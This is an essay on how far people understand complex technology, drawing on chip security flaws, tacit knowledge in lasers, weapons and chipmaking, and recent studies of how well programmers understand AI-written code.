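Meltdown, made public at the same time, let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system on most Intel processors then in use. The processor blocked such reads, but only after later instructions had already used the forbidden value and left a trace of it in the cache.

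Meltdown may show a weakness in modular design or just a bad decision within one module. Intel said its processors were working as designed, but AMD's did not pass forbidden values on to later instructions, so Intel's engineers could have prevented the attack without outside help. Spectre is clearer evidence of a weakness in modular design, because it affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm and depended on guessing, which all of them needed for speed.

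Processors had been guessing in this way since the 1990s. In 2017 several researchers and groups, including Jann Horn at Google, independently discovered the flaws. They had to think about operating systems, guessing and caches together, which most engineers had not needed to do because of the layers.

Simon's building helps to explain why the flaws lasted so long. The layers of a processor are nearly decomposable, and for most purposes programmers can ignore small differences in timing. But near-decomposability guarantees only that the effects between parts are weak, and weak effects can still carry information. A person with a sensitive enough thermometer could tell whether somebody in the next room had switched on a heater. An attacker can likewise repeat a measurement thousands of times until a tiny difference becomes clear, so approximations that work well for ordinary use can fail against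 someone who is looking for the exceptions.

Engineers also made the repairs at several layers. Operating system developers put most of the system's memory out of reach of ordinary programs, which stopped Meltdown but slowed some computers. Compiler writers added instructions that limit the processor's guessing at risky points, browser makers gave web pages less precise clocks, and chip designers changed later processors. The companies had about half a year between Horn's report and the public announcement. Researchers kept finding related attacks in the following years, so the engineers had repaired particular faults without yet knowing everything the hardware could leak.

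### What the person in charge understands

ASML's technology chiefs have had unusually broad experience. Martin van den Brink joined in 1984 after seeing a picture of a lithography machine and noticing that it combined mechanics, optics and software. He led the company's technology until 2024. His successor, Marco Pieters, trained as a mathematician, started as a software engineer in 1999 and then worked across all areas of the business, according to ASML (2026).

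Somebody with that background can explain what each module is for and how it affects the others. If the light source were going to be made brighter, they could predict that the optics would heat up and that the mirrors might need better cooling. If the machine developed a fault, they could work out which module it was probably in. They could not polish a mirror to the required smoothness, and might not know why a particular coating fails. So they can explain and adapt the machine at the level of modules, but need other people for most repairs inside one.

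But ASML's technology chief is only in charge of a machine that prints chips. Another person directs the process steps at the factory that uses the machine, and a chief architect at the company that designs the processor decides how it will carry out instructions. The architect can explain why the processor adds correctly and quickly while treating transistors as switches with known delays. Nobody knows all three jobs as well as each of these people knows their own. Read was right about the pencil in this respect, but the chip is a much harder case because a factory chemist can still understand a pencil.

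Whether the architect understands the chip depends on the account of understanding. On Kvanvig's account, the architect has a good claim to understand the design because they grasp how its main parts fit together. The abilities that Hills lists apply to one fact at a time, so the architect may understand why the adder is fast but not why the chip comes out of the factory without defects. It is most accurate to say that the architect understands the processor's design but not its manufacture. Before 2018, even the best architects also missed an important fact about the design, because it concerned timing, which the interface left out.

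The engineers as a group have a stronger claim to understanding a chip than any one of them does. Together, and with their design software, they can explain nearly every part of it, adapt the design every year or two, and fix most of what goes wrong. They do worst with effects that cross several layers and are nobody's responsibility, such as the Spectre security flaw.

A lemma's statement is a better interface than any in a chip. Once somebody has proved the lemma, a mathematician can rely on its statement without knowing how the proof works, whereas an engineer who relies only on a module's interface may later find that the module overheats. But engineers divide a chip into modules so that people can work on them separately, and a machine-written proof need not be divided in a way that suits people.

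A company can also lose its understanding of a machine it built. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines are still in use, but the engineers who know them are retiring, and the company has had to recover documents and reverse-engineer parts of its own product.

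## Knowledge that written instructions leave out

Even a complete set of documents for ASML's older machines would not contain everything its retiring engineers know. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell".

One of Polanyi's examples is cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side stays up by steering into a curve on that side. If *v* is the speed, θ the angle of lean and *g* the strength of gravity, the radius of the curve has to be

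*r* = *v*²/(*g* tan θ).

A cyclist leaning 10 degrees at 5 metres a second must steer a curve with a radius of about 14 metres to stay balanced. At twice the speed, the radius is four times as large. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula behind these figures, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind, *relational* tacit knowledge, is what people could say but have not said. They may want to keep it secret, assume everybody knows it, or not realise that it matters.

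*Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks it can be described. Engineers can program a robot to balance on a bicycle, but a person can't follow the program, because nobody can calculate and steer fast enough.

*Collective* tacit knowledge is what people learn only by living in a community. A cyclist in traffic needs it to judge which drivers will give way, and customs differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins locates this knowledge in society and compares individuals to parasites that feed on it. Collins also thought machines could not acquire it. Language models have since learned a good deal of it from text, so living among people is apparently not the only way to learn it. But they learned it from vast amounts of ordinary writing, and no set of instructions would have been enough.

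### Who managed to build a TEA laser

The best-known evidence about tacit knowledge comes from a study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. Higher pressure gives more power but tends to make the electric current through the gas collapse into a spark. The laboratory avoided this by using pulses too short for a spark to form and sending them across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

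For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins looked for every British laboratory that had built such a laser or was trying to. He found seven in the summer of 1971 by asking each laboratory for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department, a check of grant applications and a search of the literature turned up no more. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether somebody had learned to build one.

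Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people at a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or longer stays. Scientists twice described failing to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes how the laser's circuit diagram showed one connection correctly but not how long the wire could be. The wire runs from the top electrode to a large, heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, but the wire would then be so long that its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. People who had visited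 another laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Often the successful builders did not know what mattered either. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how this type of laser worked. Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

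The study shows that the documents available in 1971 were not enough, but it does not show that no document could be. Some scientists were hiding things from competitors, and one said to Collins that he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists published the early articles mainly to establish who had been first. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but began by telephoning the people who wrote it to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory had succeeded. He also warned that he had chosen an unusually suitable case, a new experimental technique that nobody had learned as a student.

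A later case involved a much longer delay. The quality factor of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Russian physicists measured very high values for sapphire around 1980, but Western groups did not repeat the result until the summer of 1999. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. For example, the thread that holds the crystal needs a very thin coat of grease, which a Russian physicist sometimes applied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose.

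### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

If some knowledge passes only from person to person, it can disappear when people stop using it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons, using the historical record and interviews with weapons designers. The designers relied on computer programs that simplified what happens in an explosion. They needed judgement to decide whether a difference between prediction and measurement mattered. They had acquired that judgement over years of designing and testing alongside experienced colleagues.

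The wartime physicists underestimated this part of the work. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people.

The Manhattan Project took about three years to build an atomic bomb. Later programmes were slower, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945, even with a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain took nearly six years from its decision in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But tacit knowledge is only one possible reason for these delays. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country needs, including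 enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and money.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Building them again would partly require reinvention rather than copying. The qualification is important because in the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. Nobody built it, so the exercise did not test the skills needed for manufacture. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, more realistically treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the unravelling of materials and institutions.

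### Fogbank

The United States accidentally tested part of this argument when it stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 warheads its submarines carry, around the end of the 1980s. In 2000 the government decided to resume production so that it could refurbish the warheads. By then it had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of how to make Fogbank, according to the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, as reported in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

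Two official bodies explained the trouble differently. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the process. The NNSA, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, described the problems as normal for a new production line but agreed that retirements had made them worse.

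Better records might not have been enough, because the original makers had not known that an impurity in their material was essential. After engineers had built a new plant, the material it produced was not good enough, and they eventually traced the fault to the missing impurity. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* presents the impurity as the main point of the Los Alamos article. According to the popular website Historic Mysteries, modern cleaning had removed a substance from the raw materials that the old methods had left in.

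If so, even a retired expert could not have told the new team what was wrong. The old process had worked partly by luck, and nobody knew why it worked until the new team found out. The agency says today's Fogbank is at least as good as the original. The new team can now control the impurity deliberately, so it understands the material better than the people who first made it.

The Fogbank case supports the claim that a country can lose the ability to make something and have to reinvent it. It also shows that a determined government can reinvent it within a decade. But that government still had working warheads, samples of the old material and laboratories full of weapons scientists, none of which would be available long after complete disarmament.

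### Copying a factory without knowing what matters

Chip manufacturers face the Fogbank problem whenever they move a process to a new factory. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Intel's former chairman Craig Barrett recalls that the company was good at invention but weak at manufacturing, and Japanese competitors often undersold Intel on its own products. Its engineers used to treat each move as a chance to improve the process. For one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and it took about a year to match the old factory's yield, the share of chips that work.

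Intel then adopted a method called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They copied even the diameter of each pipe and the number of bends in it. Such small details could matter, since the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect.

They compared the two factories at four levels: the gases, temperatures and other inputs to each step; the output of each step; small test structures on the wafer; and the finished chips. If the results differed, they had to find the cause. They could not, for example, make up for a thin film by running the machine a little longer, because this might upset something nobody was measuring.

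Copying also makes faults easier to trace. Suppose two factories differ in 30 ways, and a fault comes either from one difference or from two acting together. There are 30 + 435 = 465 possible causes. With only two differences, there are three. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring of one generation of chips, Intel's engineers suspected only two causes. Within a week they had found the actual one, a typing error in a recipe.

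Two new factories matched the original line's yield from the start. The method transferred knowledge that nobody could state, because engineers could reproduce the right pipe without knowing why it was right. It did not help them understand the process, and they copied many useless details along with the essential ones. Intel did not use the method to develop new processes, where engineers have to change things. If a team had been able to copy the old Fogbank process exactly, including the impure raw materials, it might have avoided the problem without ever discovering the impurity.

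### TSMC's move to Arizona

When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for long periods of training. In 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it brought technicians over from Taiwan. In the summer of 2024, about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

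The move worked. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, said that the yield in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. The figure was early, TSMC does not regularly publish its yields, and it had been refining the process in Taiwan for years. Still, a large gap in what the new staff had learned would probably have lowered the yield.

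By July 2026 the first factory was increasing its output and contributing to profits, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. It now supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the second factory should begin mass-producing more advanced chips in the second half of 2027, and that TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December. Cheng (2026), in *Rebuilding the American edge*, still describes restoring long-lost technical expertise as one of the project's difficulties. A region can have a successful factory and still lack the expertise to build the next one without help.

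### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

China has been trying to acquire similar knowledge without its owners' help. Export controls have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to Chinese customers. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers, some working under false names, completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. The account relies mainly on unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said that the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers.

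The project also has about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines. A camera films each desk, and workers earn a bonus for a successful reassembly. Filming is a sensible way to look for relational knowledge because it can capture a detail before anyone knows that it matters.

The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics. That fits how knowledge is divided in the industry, since the recruits came from ASML but Zeiss makes the mirrors. But missing equipment could also explain the lag, and Arizona is an imperfect comparison because TSMC could still buy the same machines and call the same suppliers.

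Secrecy may make the work harder. An ASML engineer can ask somebody at Zeiss why a mirror is overheating, but Huawei, which coordinates much of the Chinese effort, keeps its teams apart so that they do not know about one another's work. This makes faults that involve several modules difficult to find.

The prototype had still produced no chips in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, the start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt Chinese EUV light source, while ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the Chinese source is three to five years from mass production. Also in October, a Huawei executive acknowledged that China still depends on older deep ultraviolet machines, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

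China is further ahead with those older machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that mass production has begun. But Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* investigation reporting that one Chinese maker's flagship machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

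The Chinese government wants working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) estimates when factories will use such machines on a large scale. ASML needed 12 to 14 years for a similar stage, and counting from the date of China's prototype gives 2037 to 2039. The paper notes that China could be faster because ASML's published record shows which approaches failed, such as xenon, which ASML tried before tin. But engineers learn to make a machine reliable by running it in a working factory, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use inferior domestic machines. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that a viable machine will arrive within ten years.

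### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

All this may seem to support Ryle's view that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. Someone who knows where to find a plumber knows the fact that one can find a plumber in a certain place. "Knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammar as "knows where to find a plumber", so it should also describe knowledge of a fact. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of that way in a practical manner.

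Ryle argued against such views. If acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, nobody could ever start, because people can also consider a fact well or badly, so they would have to consider another fact before that one, and so on. Stanley and Williamson reply that knowledge can guide an action without the person considering it first. People who know that a door opens when they turn the handle usually turn it without thinking about that.

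Critics suspect that the words "in a practical manner" reintroduce the skill that the theory was meant to explain. Even if the theory is right, a manual may not be able to teach people to ride. While riding, Hannah may know that *this* is how to balance but have no words for what "this" is.

The laser study doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. "Keep the wire short" is a plain fact that is easy to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The first part of that definition, knowledge that has not been formulated, is enough to explain most of the failures in Britain. Much know-how could be written down, but nobody has done so because nobody knows which details matter.

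Instructions can't record every detail of a laboratory, because the details are endless, from the length of a wire to the colour of the bench. Choosing well which ones to include requires some understanding of why the device works. Someone who knows that the pulse has to be very fast can work out that a long wire is a problem. So when people understand a machine better, less of their knowledge about it has to stay tacit.

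### Passing each kind on

Relational knowledge is the easiest to save if somebody looks for it in time. An author can give the instructions to an outsider, see where the attempt fails and add what was missing. This works best while the original builders are still available to compare their machine with the copy. When nobody can say which details matter, a company can copy all of them, as Intel did.

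Learning a physical skill takes practice and feedback, so a retiring expert and a successor need to work together for some time. A film of the expert's hands can help, but the successor still has to practise. Engineers can sometimes build a machine to do the job instead, but people then have to know how to maintain it.

Collective knowledge survives only as long as a community keeps using it. Hiring one weapons designer or lithography engineer brings in part of what their team knew, but the rest may depend on colleagues who stayed behind. Companies and governments therefore have a reason to keep a small production line or design group running even when they do not need its output.

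Collins thought that his argument applied to theory as well as to experiments, but he did not test this on theorists. Even elementary algebra depends on unwritten rules, such as that *x* means the same in chalk as in print. A formal proof is unusual because nothing like the short wire can be missing from it. A reader may still lack a sense of which steps matter and what to try on a similar problem. Mathematicians usually learn that from people who have worked through the argument themselves. Someone who has all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof but has not worked through them is much like the go-betweens who had every detail of the laser but could not teach anyone to build it.

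## Software and circuits that no person designed

People who need to change a program may need knowledge that its text doesn't contain, even though a machine can run the program exactly as written. The Danish computer scientist Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of how the program handles its task. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

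### The theory of a program

Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written it for one programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger one. Group B received the annotated code, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Yet in several major cases group B proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, which already offered what they needed. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it useless.

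The compiler case goes further than the study of the TEA laser, whose circuit diagram did not show how long the wire could be. Group B had documents that discussed at length the compiler facilities it neglected, but it did not see that this information applied to its problem.

According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that its documents cannot do for them:

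1. explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world;
2. explain why each part is the way it is;
3. respond to a request for a change by seeing how it resembles what the program already does.

Suppose a shop's program rounds the tax on each item before adding up the bill. The code shows the rounding, but not whether the law requires it or a programmer found it convenient. Someone who tidies the code by rounding only the total may make many bills slightly wrong. A note could record the reason, but nobody can write a note for every question a later programmer might ask.

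Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought it strictly impossible to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to write a new program instead. The few cases he describes don't support so strong a claim. A new team needs a theory that works, not necessarily the old one, and the engineers who revived Fogbank came to understand it better than its original makers had. Naur is more convincing when he says that such revivals are slow and expensive.

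### What people know about code that AI wrote

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. If programmers acquire the theory of a program mainly by writing it, an AI-written program could be dead in Naur's sense as soon as it is finished, because no programmer would hold its theory. Several recent small experiments have tested this.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

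Programmers with the AI assistant averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged about 65 per cent. (Anthropic's summary also gives 67 per cent for the second group, but the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 fits the lower figure.) The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and probably learned from fixing them. The AI group was not significantly faster.

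Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it about that code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

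That quiz measured how much people had learned about a library in an hour. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how well people knew their own programs. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code without being able to look through it.

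| Question about the student's own code | Correct, with the agent | Correct, with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students who had used the agent did little better than guessing at picking out their own code. But they were as good as the other students at predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to understanding why the program works. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, and students could answer some of them from general knowledge of web pages. The two groups also did about equally well when they had to add features without the agent. The agent's users had more complete programs to build on, which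 seems to have made up for knowing less about their code.

In a third experiment, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chat assistant. The participants then looked for errors that the researchers had inserted. They found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they had written alone, 80 per cent in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. Memory accounts for part of the difference, since participants more often said they had recognised errors in their own code by remembering the original.

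The assistant saved these participants about ten minutes of programming, but searching the resulting code took them half a minute longer. For code this small, that is worthwhile unless one of the missed errors is serious. In a large system, using the assistant could take more time than it saves, because one missed error may take days to trace.

Smaller studies have found less harm. Oertel and colleagues cite two such experiments. In one, by Alakmeh and colleagues, AI made no major difference to the comprehension of 21 people. In the other, by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people completed tasks better with GitHub's Copilot but understood the existing code no better. Studies this small can easily miss a moderate effect. Fan (2026) cautions in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody has shown AI to be eroding skills across the population, and that results depend heavily on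 how the assistant works.

The evidence so far suggests that people understand code less well when AI writes it, and that they can avoid much of this loss by asking the AI about the code. But the three main experiments used small tasks and models much weaker than today's. People who give a day's work to a current agent see less of the code than the participants did, so they probably understand less of it.

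### Cognitive debt

Programmers have begun to call this kind of loss cognitive debt, after technical debt, their term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey (2026), a professor of software engineering, explains that technical debt is in the code, while cognitive debt is in the developers' minds. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quickly adopted the term and called Storey's account the best explanation so far (Willison, 2026). *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) defines it as the gap between the understanding that a person or team has and the understanding that their work requires. The practitioners in that study noticed the gap when they had to change or explain code.

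Storey's example is a team of students who, by the seventh or eighth week of a course, could not make simple changes to their program without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey does not say how much of the code came from AI, and people in a hurry can get into this position without AI.

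Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand every AI-written change before the team releases it. This would protect the team's shared theory of the software, but the team could work only as fast as its members could read. Storey later asked whether teams could also use AI to maintain that theory.

### Whether an AI can have the theory instead

People may no longer need to hold the theory of a program in their own minds if an AI can explain the code whenever they ask. Naur believed that only human minds could hold such a theory, because nobody can write down rules for seeing how a new request resembles an old one, just as nobody can write down rules for recognising a face. But neural networks now recognise faces without anyone having written such rules, so this argument does not exclude them. Naur's three criteria for having a theory are a better test of whether an AI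 has one.

Current models do best on the third, responding to requests for changes. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a change can work and still damage the program's structure, as group B's patches would have done. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics argues that language models tend to cause this kind of damage when they extend programs because they have no theory of them, although they are extremely good at following the traces of a theory in the code. Following Naur's compiler example, researchers could test this by asking an agent to extend a program and having the original programmers judge whether the extension used the existing design.

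The second criterion is harder for a model to meet. A model can describe what the rounding in the shop's program does and offer a plausible reason for it, but that reason is a guess if nobody recorded the real one. This is true even when the same model wrote the code, because models do not normally retain earlier sessions. Keeping the agent's instructions and working notes would help. The first criterion is difficult for a similar reason, since a model may describe tax law correctly in general without having the information that this shop has an exemption.

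An AI with access to the code and good records can therefore have much of a program's theory and keep the program alive in Naur's sense. A group that includes the AI may understand a program that its human members do not. Those members can come to understand it by asking the AI for explanations and testing them. If they don't, they remain epistemically dependent on the AI, which is unusually awkward when the same model wrote the code, the tests and the explanation.

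### A circuit found by trial and error

AI models write programs in languages that people designed for their own use, but some search methods produce designs with no such connection to human habits. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used one of these methods to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone.

Thompson used a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading a string of ones and zeros, and confined the circuit to a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to specify. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock. Each cell reacted in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasted about 20,000 times as long. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes the search:

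1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the chip, played both tones and measured how much the average output voltage differed between them.
3. It kept the best string and produced 49 new ones by combining the more successful strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
4. It repeated the test with the new strings.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best one switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

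To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, one after another, and left each cell fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them severely impaired the circuit, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but did not establish which.

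Engineers normally prevent such effects with modules and interfaces because, as Thompson explains, nobody could track every physical interaction at once. A search that measures only the final output doesn't need modules, and can produce circuits that rely on any physical behavior of the silicon. The evolved circuit was very compact but fragile. It made mistakes when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C, and again when evening air cooled it to 23.5 °C.

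Thompson understood the search well enough to adapt the circuit it produced, even though he could not fully explain why the circuit worked. When he loaded the best string into a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and 100 more generations of the search restored perfect performance.

### Radio chips and neural networks

Engineers have since used AI in a similar way for practical designs. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, published a method for designing the metal structures that guide signals on high-frequency radio chips. Designers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust their dimensions. The Princeton method treats the surface as a grid of small squares, each either metal or empty. A neural network predicts how any pattern will behave, much faster than a full simulation could. A search can therefore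 try many patterns and find a good one within minutes.

The resulting layouts look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. They are less mysterious than Thompson's circuit, because engineers can use the laws of electromagnetism to predict what each pattern will do and confirm it by simulation before they make the chip. But engineers don't know which part of the pattern does what, so if they need a different frequency, they can't tell which squares to change and have to run the search again.

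Neural networks are designs found by search. Engineers know the training procedure exactly. The network makes a prediction, and a program calculates how to change each of the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, then adjusts them all slightly. This is repeated many times. Knowing the procedure does not tell anyone what the finished numbers do. Researchers can sometimes work that out for a small network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed how one had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It represented the numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometric formulas. Nobody has a comparable account of a whole large language model.

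### Proof as a partial substitute

People who do not understand a program can still ask for a proof that it has a particular property. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however the AI arrived at it. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

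A common security flaw is a memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for it. Tests check only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input within stated limits. Anthropic gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips, with proofs that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the programs do only one thing at a time.

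A program can also be free of memory errors and still not do its job. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would never read outside its memory. To rule it out, somebody has to specify what sorting means. Requiring the output to be in order is not enough, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Kleppmann expects writing specifications to become the hard part. Number theorists had an agreed formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to check Alpöge's code against, but most programs have no agreed specification, and writing one requires the knowledge of the world that Naur lists first.

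A proof about a program also relies on a description of the machine that runs it. The program in the Spectre example checks every position before it reads from its list. A proof of memory safety based on the instruction set would have held for that program, but the attacker could still have learned the secret from cache timing.

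## Whether advanced knowledge can be taught piece by piece

A proof that a program is safe does not explain how the program works. Teachers usually explain difficult things in steps, which suggests that any body of knowledge can be ordered so that anyone who has learned the earlier pieces can learn the next one. If so, the only obstacle to understanding a very long proof or a complicated machine is the time it takes to study it.

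The claim that advanced knowledge can be taught piece by piece needs limits on the size of each piece and on the total learning time. If a piece can be any size, the claim is trivially true, because a whole subject could be one piece. If the total time has no limit, the pieces could take 1,000 years to learn, which is no use to anybody. The useful version of the claim is that a subject can be divided into pieces and ordered so that a person needs at most a few hours to learn each piece after the ones before it, and less than a working life to learn them all.

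The pieces must also include an explanation of what the steps are for. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already a sequence of small steps in a workable order, but it isn't a course on the theorem because it lacks that explanation.

### Prerequisites and states of knowledge

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Robert Gagné worked backward from a skill to find what pupils need to learn first. He asked what a person would already have to be able to do to learn the skill from instructions alone, then asked the same about each answer until he reached skills that all the pupils had. He called the result a learning hierarchy. In a 1962 study, seven ninth-grade boys learned to find formulas for the sums of number series, and with very few exceptions a boy who had mastered one skill had also mastered those below it. Seven boys are too few to establish much, and when Richard White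 reviewed this kind of research in 1973, he also found that many studies had tested each skill with only one question.

Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne gave the idea a mathematical form in 1985. They describe a learner by a knowledge state, which is the set of skills the person has, and a subject by a knowledge space, which is the collection of all possible knowledge states. A small example is the proof by norms that the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares.

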